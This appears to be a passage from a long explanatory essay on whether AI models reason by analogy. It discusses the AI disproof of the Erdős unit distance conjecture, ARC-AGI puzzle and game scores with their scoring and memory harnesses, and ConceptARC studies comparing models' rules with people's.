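Chen and colleagues also built a harness, inspired by Copycat, in which Gemini suggests several possible sources and GPT 5.2 turns them into code, tests the code on the examples and revises it. It solved 9 of 17 tasks chosen mainly because the models did badly on them unaided. One was a task about the refraction of light that none of the four models had solved in twelve attempts. The models therefore had more ability than their unaided scores suggest. ARCANA is good evidence that models of late 2025 used everyday analogies less reliably than students did, but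 weak evidence that the models couldn't think of those analogies.

### How AI solved the unit distance problem

In *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview with The MIT Press Reader, Holyoak said that AI had yet to produce "the initial analogical spark", which he specified must advance knowledge. A possible example came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that one of its unreleased models had solved a geometry problem from 1946 by using number theory.

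The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbors at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance. On an ordinary grid, two points are √65 apart if one is 4 across and 7 up from the other, or 8 across and 1 up, since 4² + 7² = 8² + 1² = 65. Counting all directions, a point has 16 neighbors at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those neighbors at distance 1, which gives about 8n pairs instead of 2n. Larger numbers can be sums of two squares in more ways, but using them requires a larger grid. The best Erdős could get was n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement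 could avoid this.

The number 65 works so well because of how it factors. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao treats each point as a complex number, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The grid points are then the Gaussian integers, which have prime factors just as whole numbers do. Among them, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. These are the two kinds of step on the grid, both of length √65. Using more primes that split this way gives more choices of factor, and so more steps of equal length.

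Number theorists study many other systems in which primes split. Each has a degree, which is the number of ordinary numbers needed to specify one member. The Gaussian integers have degree 2. In some systems of high degree, a single prime such as 101 splits into as many factors as the degree. Roughly speaking, the number of steps of equal length then grows exponentially with the degree.

The number of points grows too. Suppose a system gives at most B^f points and at least A^f pairs at distance 1, where f is half the degree. The number of pairs is then at least the number of points raised to the power log A / log B. If A is larger than B, this exponent is greater than 1, and unlike Erdős's exponent, it doesn't shrink as f increases. To keep A above B, the proof needs an infinite sequence of systems whose members don't become too thinly spread as the degree rises. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich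 showed how to obtain such a sequence, called an infinite class field tower, in the 1960s. The members of each system form a lattice in many dimensions, and the last step is to project part of it onto a plane.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One choice of numbers in their version gives a power of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, soon raised the power to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, this means about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This gain is small, but Erdős had conjectured that there would be essentially none.

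The old construction served as the source for the new one:

| Erdős's grid | The 2026 construction |
|---|---|
| One number system, the Gaussian integers | A sequence of systems of increasing degree |
| More and more primes | A fixed set of primes, which split into more and more factors |
| A larger and larger piece of the grid | A piece of the lattice with a fixed radius |
| Many steps of length 1 from each point | Many steps of length 1 from each point |

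Only the last row carries over unchanged. In the other three, whatever Erdős held fixed now varies, or the reverse.

### How far apart were the subjects?

Going from the Gaussian integers to other number systems is not a big step for a number theorist. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, called the construction "a natural, albeit highly non-trivial, generalisation" of the original grid. The connection to class field towers was more distant. Alon and colleagues list earlier uses of them in error-correcting codes and sphere packing, but those problems already involve many dimensions, so a high-dimensional lattice is an obvious thing to try. It is less obvious for the unit distance problem, which is about points in a plane.

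Several of the mathematicians explained why people had missed it. Sawin showed that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single system of the right type gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so the natural first experiment wouldn't suggest that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but he called that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

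Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had gathered them a month earlier and asked for one, but that nobody had any particular reason to ask. If she is right, the experts, like the students who had memorized the fortress story, had the knowledge they needed but lacked the hint to use it. Nobody can test her belief now, and Tsimerman warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

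As far as the published accounts show, the model had no such hint. OpenAI says it tried a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems, without training it specifically for mathematics or aiming it at this problem. The model's written reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", referring to the systems described above. This looks like the spark that Holyoak had said was missing. People chose the problem for the model, but they also chose the tumor problem for the students. This result counts against the claim that AI would be slow to develop analogical reasoning, because even a defender of the models had thought they still lacked the ability to retrieve analogies from a distant subject.

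### "Trained on everything"

In the 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell's doubt about transfer came from this example. If the model had read all of number theory and geometry, perhaps it had nothing to transfer.

In the radiation experiments, the students without a hint had also been through all the material, since they could recite most of the fortress story, and 12 out of 15 still failed. People can know two subjects without connecting them. It therefore makes sense to say that a solver transfers knowledge if it applies something it knows to a problem for which nobody had shown it that the knowledge was useful. By that definition, the unit distance result is an unusually clear case. The model can't have seen the answer in training, because nobody had one. Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in the field had tried the problem.

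Mitchell's point still has some force, because nobody knows how much of the link the model had already seen. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the written reasoning probably indicates that the model used existing papers on class field towers. If it had also read about the codes and the sphere packings, it had seen such towers help with problems a little like this one, so linking geometry to number theory was a smaller step than it sounds.

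Gowers suggested measuring such a leap by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, with surprising hints counting for more. This resembles Gick and Holyoak's method. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Others would be to generalize Erdős's grid, and then to consider a sequence of systems of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the series would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a related problem about distances. He admitted that he was "speculating wildly". The measure doesn't depend on what the solver has read, so it would apply to a model as well as to a person.

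Mitchell herself limited the objection. She thought "trained on everything" might be meaningful for mathematics or computer code, but clearly not for everything about being human. The objection should therefore be weakest for sources that people know by handling things, such as ropes and melting ice. But in ARCANA, Gemini usually recognized those sources and failed at using them, so a lack of suitable training data doesn't seem to have been its main problem.

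### Luck, junk and selection

Mitchell compared the new model with an old program by Douglas Lenat, which she thought was called EURISKO. People had to sort that program's good ideas from its junk. The comparison raises the question of how many wrong paths the new model took.

Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reported that it went quickly through a vast array of ideas from all over mathematics, most of them attempts at a counterexample, but that once it reached the crucial idea, it worked toward the proof "quite methodically". Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics of the proof in one go, and that people then worked on the writing with another OpenAI tool. So the model dropped the bad ideas and developed the good one by itself, without a person having to sort through hundreds of fragments. On Mitchell's account, Lenat's program could not do this.

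The comparison fits better across many problems than within a single one. Daniel Litt observed that the best mathematics AI had produced without human help came from running models through lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood added that a success like this one doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Somebody still had to separate the good proofs from the bad, and OpenAI asked Litt and others to check this one. A proof is easier to judge than an "interesting" idea, though, because it is either correct or not. In fields where checking a suggestion takes months in a laboratory, a model that produces one good analogy among many bad ones would be much less useful.

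Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer doing by trying lots of things and getting lucky. After seeing the solution, he still thought AI had a special advantage in problems like this, where encyclopedic knowledge and unlimited patience help a lot. But he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to explain away. Other mathematicians could build on the result regardless of how much luck or insight had produced it. The same month, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) disproved another well-known conjecture and cited the work on unit distances.

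### How varied are the analogies models suggest?

One spectacular case is weak evidence of how often models find useful sources. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models sentences and short stories and collected ten analogies from each model for each one. Even when the instructions called for distinct and varied analogies, each set of ten fell into only about two subject groups on average. Grok-4.5 did best, with 3.5. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models kept returning to books and quiet rivers. Some models also gave very similar analogies to one another, so asking a second model may not help much. Instructions to be more varied did widen the range of analogies, but their quality tended to fall.

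In ARCANA, Gemini's analogies similarly mentioned gravity in 59 of the 200 tasks, compared with 7 for people, sometimes when gravity had nothing to do with the rule. Models also share people's tendency to rely on surface similarity. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark of stories on which language models did well when truly analogous stories also looked similar on the surface, and struggled when they didn't.

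Preferring a few familiar sources is a handicap in research, where the useful source is often one nobody has tried. But Shen and colleagues tested only models, and people asked for ten analogies for a proverb might well repeat themselves too. Half of the models were small and limited to 100 tokens per answer, whereas the unit distance model could discard its first ideas and keep looking. The two results are compatible if models start with obvious sources and reach unusual ones only when they have room to search and a way to tell that the obvious ones have failed.

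Shen and colleagues also did not test spontaneous retrieval, because their task explicitly called for an analogy. A closer equivalent of the 1980 experiment would bury a useful story in a long document, give the model a new problem later, and compare its answers with and without a hint to use the story. The original tumor problem would no longer work, because its solution is in any large model's training data.

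## Working out unfamiliar rules in the ARC-AGI tests

ARCANA took its format from the ARC-AGI tests, but its puzzles reward knowledge of pulleys and melting ice. Chollet's main principle in designing the original puzzles was that knowledge of the world should help as little as possible. He wanted to see how well a solver copes with almost nothing but a few examples.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

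Suppose two people become equally good at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. By Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, the fast learner is more intelligent, provided that neither had a head start from knowing a similar game. Chollet's formula averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

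Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the new, relevant information it gets from practice, so repeated examples stop counting once it has learned from them. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that practice leaves out, which is zero if whatever worked in practice also works in the test. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the solution, written as the shortest possible computer program. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill at the same task, one with experience of 0.2 and the other with 0.5. All else being equal, the first scores twice as high, because its priors and experience total 0.3, half the second's 0.6.

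Nobody can calculate this exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet therefore built a test that limits priors and experience. The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles that he made by hand. Each puzzle limits experience by giving the solver only about three examples of an unfamiliar rule. To limit priors, he tried to make the puzzles require only knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood, such as that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and that one small number is larger than another. The puzzles contain no language and no pictures of real things.

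Memorizing answers shouldn't help, because each puzzle has its own rule and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private. He also avoided generating puzzles with a program, since a developer who figured out how the program worked could solve the whole test at once. He wrote that an ideal test would avoid tasks for which anyone can produce new examples at will, so that nobody could practice for it.

### Solving one puzzle

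In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves toward a blue shape and stops when they touch. Here is a simplified version with a single row of cells, using R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . . B | . . . R B |
| Example 2 | B . . R | B R . . |
| Test | . R . . . . B | ? |

After the first example, a solver might think that red moves three cells to the right. The second example rules this out, because red moves two cells to the left. "Red moves until it touches blue" fits both, so the answer is . . . . . R B. The real puzzle has whole shapes on a two-dimensional grid. The solver must also work out the size of the answer grid, and gets no credit unless every cell is right.

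Mitchell described ARC in 2021 as a collection of visual analogy tasks, and the description fits. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves a different distance in a different direction in each example, but its relation to the blue object stays the same. In another, the answer is whichever object appears most often in the input, so the corresponding objects in two examples need not look alike.

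But the puzzles don't test retrieval. The solver is given all the examples and doesn't have to recall a useful case from a distant subject. In this respect, the solver is like Gick and Holyoak's students after the hint.

### Analogy, search and perception

A program can also solve many of these puzzles by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on its third test, describes a program that won a 2020 competition and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. It tried combinations of operations that people had written until one turned the example inputs into the example outputs. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet estimated that this kind of search could solve up to half of the first test, ARC-AGI-1. So a good part of that test didn't require human-like concepts.

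By Chollet's 2019 formula, a program that searches like this could count as very intelligent, because the formula measures how much information a system needs, not how much computing it does. He mentioned computing only as something others might add. But when the foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, it wrote that solving the puzzles by brute force "would not represent true intelligence" (ARC Prize, 2025). It also began to publish costs alongside scores and dropped the puzzles that programs had solved in 2020.

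Some failures may have more to do with perception than reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examined how models that take images as input did on three sets of ARC-like puzzles, and found that about 80% of their failures came from misidentifying objects in the picture. Language models usually get the official ARC grids as numbers, so this doesn't show how much perception affected those scores. But spotting a vertical line in rows of digits is presumably no easier than spotting one in a picture.

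*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the puzzles all have the same narrow structure, in which the solver must find the simplest rule that fits and only one answer is correct. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a definition of intelligence tied to such puzzles may measure only a talent for them. Both objections weaken the case for calling a high scorer intelligent, but neither explains why a system would fail at puzzles that many people find easy.

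### Six years of scores

The table combines figures from several ARC Prize publications. The scores from July 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% and 87.5% | – | – |
| March 2025 | Models at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 | – | 0–4% | – |
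| March 2026 | Models at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | Under 1% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2, 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

For more than four years, results on the first test supported the skeptics. Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but their scores barely rose. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle.

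That version of o3 had trained on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 had not trained on them directly, and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that it scored 41% at one setting and 53% at another. The released version was also a different model and ran with less computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the lack of direct training on the puzzles.

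ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used harder rules. Several rules might apply at once and affect one another, a rule might depend on context, or the solver might have to treat a shape as a symbol. At launch, ARC Prize reported a human score of 100%, meaning that at least two people had solved each puzzle. Its human testers averaged 60%.

ARC Prize also runs competitions for smaller systems with limited computing. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85% with programs anyone can download and run offline. Within about a year, the ability to solve these puzzles had spread well beyond the largest AI companies.

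### Why the scores rose

To explain the jump in December 2024, Chollet said that an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves whichever one fits the prompt. This works well on familiar tasks, but a new puzzle requires the solver to combine old programs into a new one. He thought o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which acts as a program written in ordinary language, though he acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked inside.

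Evidence suggests that long reasoning improved models' scores. GPT-4.5, a large model that answered without it, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. A year later, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the newest models without long reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Mitchell was therefore right, at least about these puzzles, to doubt that more data alone would teach a system like GPT-3 to abstract. But the method that worked arrived within four years and was still built on a language model.

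Other systems improved through test-time training, in which a network adjusts its connections using a puzzle's own examples before it answers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, credit this and guided program search with raising the best competition score from 33% to 55.5% in a year. CompressARC is an extreme case, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no earlier training. It trains on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes and solves about 20% of the first test. So some of the puzzles require no stored knowledge beyond what the designers built into the network.

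Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the main advance of 2025. In this loop, a system proposes a rule, tries it on the examples, and uses the errors to revise it. The system can check its own guesses because the correct rule must turn every example input into its output. The company Poetiq added such a loop to Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

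Hofstadter insisted that a machine must be able to notice when its description of a situation has failed and then build another. Copycat did this with strings of letters. Refinement loops and reasoning models also do it when they work on a puzzle. In one ARC puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that its proposed solution might not fit all the constraints and decided to "explore alternative arrangements". This doesn't show that the new description is one a person would have chosen.

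Practice on similar puzzles probably also helped. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and then train on the reasoning that worked. This process could produce millions of puzzles. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites Gemini 3's familiarity with ARC's color scheme as part of the evidence.

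If so, the tests no longer meet Chollet's condition that nobody can practice for them. By his definition, a model that has seen a million similar puzzles has a great deal of experience, so a high score is weaker evidence of its intelligence. But the model still has to solve private puzzles with rules it has not seen, and that skill matters for forecasting what machines can do, however they acquired it. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that draws the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related grids.

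### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a better test would be interactive, so that a solver could try out its ideas. ARC-AGI-3 works this way. It consists of 135 simple video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says they have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals." The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

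In a game called cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to use these keys to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen, but learns the controls and the goal only by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Besides finding the rules, the player has to decide what to try, guess what counts as winning and plan a series of moves, so analogy is a smaller part of this test than of the grid puzzles.

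The designers also had to keep players from winning by luck. ARC Prize released a few games early, in 2025, and found that random search could beat some of them. For the full test, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The models of early 2026 almost all failed, although their written reasoning shows that they drew plenty of analogies. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games, using AI tools to find the errors and a person to check them. The models kept mistaking the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout because of how it looked, then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

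These are analogies based on surface similarity, the kind that people also tend to retrieve first. The models had trouble testing them. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick with it, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but never committed to it. In the game cd82, Opus knew what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never worked out that it should use them to copy the picture. In another game, it passed the first level while believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing, and Opus never recovered. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the whole test and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

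### How ARC Prize scores the games

A level's score is the number of actions a typical successful person needed divided by the number the AI needed, then squared. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. If the AI took 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. Only actions that affect the game count, and the AI has unlimited time to think between them.

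The technical paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level on which the AI does better than the person. Its text limits the score to 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 115%. The difference affects only how much a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another, because the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

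The example with 100 actions wouldn't occur in an official test either, because *ARC-AGI-3* specifies that the run ends once the AI has taken five times as many actions as the person. The AI would have to stop after 50 and get nothing for the level. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%, and a model that finished every level of every game at the slowest permitted pace would score 4% overall. The models of March 2026 scored under 1% mainly because they failed to finish most levels, not because of the squaring.

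The Decoder reported at launch that ARC Prize compared the AI with the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later replaced that player with the median among those who finished the level, so a perfect score now means matching a typical successful player. It made the change because one lucky early choice could give a player an unbeatable result. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, and said the two changes together moved scores by about half a percentage point.

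The 100% score for people means that at least two people finished each game. A forum user, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", that is, choosing the analysis to get the desired result. The complaint is unfair to the AI scores, since the models did fail, but it is reasonable about the human ones, because a typical person doesn't finish every game. In ARC Prize's results for its 25 public games, which are meant to be easier than the private ones, players reached the end in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 players did. Some players may simply have given up, as they had about 20 minutes per game and earned only $5 for finishing it.

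### What the model can remember

ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the model's notes, makes it play like a person with a notepad and no memory. A second harness uses the developer's own memory tools to keep the hidden reasoning as well, compressing it when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
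|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better at the lowest effort setting with its reasoning kept than at the highest setting with notes alone. The best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 instead of $26,098. In games that Astra solved both ways, keeping the reasoning halved the tokens it used. With notes alone, it had evidently spent much of its effort redoing reasoning it had already done.

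OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) casts doubt on some of the earlier low scores. The company wrote that GPT-5.6's results had puzzled it because the model had already solved longstanding problems in mathematics. Keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history tripled its scores. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model had solved any level after the first with the official harness.

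There were signs of the same thing in March. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model run code to look up and analyze its past moves. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored zero both ways. ARC Prize took this as a reason to distrust specially built harnesses, whose strategies may suit some games and not others. But the first result also shows that a score of zero didn't always mean the model couldn't learn the game.

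So the early scores partly measured memory. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' view in 2025 that memory was probably the weakest part of the leading models. Something similar happened with the letter puzzles, where GPT-4 did much better once it could run code. In both cases, researchers would have misidentified the weakness if they had taken a low score as proof that the model couldn't find the rule.

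Memory doesn't explain most of the change, however. Tripling the 7.78% that ARC Prize recorded for GPT-5.6 would still give only about 23%. With notes alone, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore a misleading headline. The harness accounts for the last 37 points, and only because the model could make good use of what it remembered. GPT-6.2's perfect score in November also depended on this kind of harness, according to Faisal.

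Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is for. Keeping the model's reasoning makes its conditions more like those of the human players, who kept their memories, and gives it no hints about the games. But ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to manage with notes alone. It now publishes both scores.

### Fewer actions than people

With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people do. The designers had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need to explore much more than a person.

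This result is especially significant under Chollet's definition, which treats a system as more intelligent if it learns from less experience. But the definition also accounts for prior knowledge, and Astra's is hard to compare with a person's. The designers tried to avoid anything resembling existing games, but a model that has read about thousands of games may still start with more useful ideas than a person.

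The number of actions is also an incomplete measure of effort. People often find it easier to press a key and see what happens than to think first, and ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games, not for using fewer actions. Astra could think at length before every action without lowering its score. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while a human attempt cost about $13, so people were much cheaper even allowing for the games they didn't finish.

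Astra's score could also reflect practice. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could raise a model's score by training it on large numbers of imitation games, without making it better at anything else. The private games differ from the public ones to make this harder. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra offers no evidence that this happened, but doesn't rule it out. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 had scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, so high scores were not limited to one company's model.

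### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general AI

Results from the earlier tests are evidence against the sufficiency claim, that general ability follows once machines can make analogies. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 7.78% on the games. Memory explains part of that gap. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games, while xAI's Grok 4.7 had scored lower on the puzzles (61.4%) but higher on the games (10.05%). A model could be good at finding a rule from examples and still be poor at exploring, choosing a goal and learning from its mistakes.

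The leading models have since learned to do those things too, at least in these games. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not call the model general AI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The real world is messier and has no defined end point. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the model's compact symbolic notes as something he had long argued for, but said nobody knew how robust the ability was. He expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks outside the test.

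These are reasonable grounds for caution, but ARC Prize's standard is becoming harder to apply. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that general AI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself next. Most people can't improve an AI system, and few find innovation easy. If ARC Prize has to test abilities like these to find a gap, that will be some evidence that the gap Chollet described is closing. To show that it still exists, somebody would need to create new tasks that ordinary people can do and the models of late 2026 can't.

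## Whether correct answers rest on human-like concepts

A model could get a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI tests with rules that work but differ from the ones a person would have found. A skeptic can therefore still doubt that machines make analogies as people do.

In the 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell illustrated performance without competence with a student who has memorized a textbook problem and its solution but can't solve a slightly different version. The opposite also happens, as when a student who could solve the problem freezes during the exam. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that people who study language models look hard for undeserved high scores and seldom for undeserved low ones.

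Mitchell's example from AI was a system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It did well even when researchers left out the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions correlated with the right answers. A model that solves analogy puzzles by using the relation the designer had in mind should also solve other puzzles about that relation. But a model could instead be relying on a coincidence in the examples, and then its score would be a poor guide to how it will do on those other puzzles.

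### ConceptARC

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) uses groups of related puzzles to make it harder to succeed through coincidences. It covers 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten ARC-style puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape, while in another, the solver must keep only the lines that point the same way. A solver might get one of these right by a trick, but the same trick is unlikely to work on most puzzles about that concept.

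The puzzles are easier than Chollet's originals. With three attempts at each grid, people averaged over 90% on 11 of the 16 concepts. GPT-4 scored below 30% on all but one.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a paper they revised in 2026, gave the 480 grids to three reasoning models of 2025. Mitchell was a member of the team. Each model had one attempt and had to state its rule in words as well as produce the grid. In one version the model received the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a color. In the other it received pictures. Some runs also let the model write and run code. At a medium level of reasoning effort, the scores were as follows:

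| Solver | Text | Text with code | Images | Images with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

With text input, o3 did slightly better than people, who worked from pictures. Claude's score of 60.2% was low partly because of formatting errors, and it rose to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues also accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

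The team then sorted the written rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fit the examples without capturing the concept, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples. The sorting takes some judgment, and four team members who independently sorted the same 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

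In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and leave the rest. Here is a simplified version with three shapes, where the number after each color is its code:

| | Top shape | Middle shape | Bottom shape | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 cells, blue (1) | 3 cells, green (3) | 2 cells, red (2) | Top and bottom |
| Example 2 | 2 cells, red (2) | 2 cells, yellow (4) | 2 cells, blue (1) | Top and bottom |
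| Test | 4 cells, yellow (4) | 2 cells, blue (1) | 3 cells, red (2) | ? |

One participant wrote a rule to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule was nearly the same. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, put the lower color code first when two were the same size, and remove the first two.

Gemini's rule works for both examples. In the first, the blue and red shapes are the smallest, so the rule removes them. In the second, all three shapes are the same size, so the rule uses their codes and again removes blue and red. But in the test, it removes the middle and bottom shapes and leaves the top one, which is the wrong answer. Gemini's answer to the real puzzle was also wrong, even though its rule had fit every example.

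The rule o3 wrote was to remove every shape of the smallest size. This works for Example 1 but would delete all three shapes in Example 2, so the rule counts as incorrect.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colors that appeared least often, sort their codes and take the second one, or the only one if there was just one. This rule produced the correct grid, so scoring only the grid would have given it full credit.

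### How often the models found the intended rule

The table shows how Beger and colleagues classified the rules that came with correct grids. The models' figures are for text with code.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
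| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can substantially overestimate a model's competence at human-like abstraction.

The comparison with people is less certain because nearly a fifth of the participants' rules were missing or too vague to judge. The true human figure could be anywhere between 7% and 26%. It would be 26%, about the same as o3's, only if all of those participants had the wrong idea, which seems unlikely. The 2023 study also didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong.

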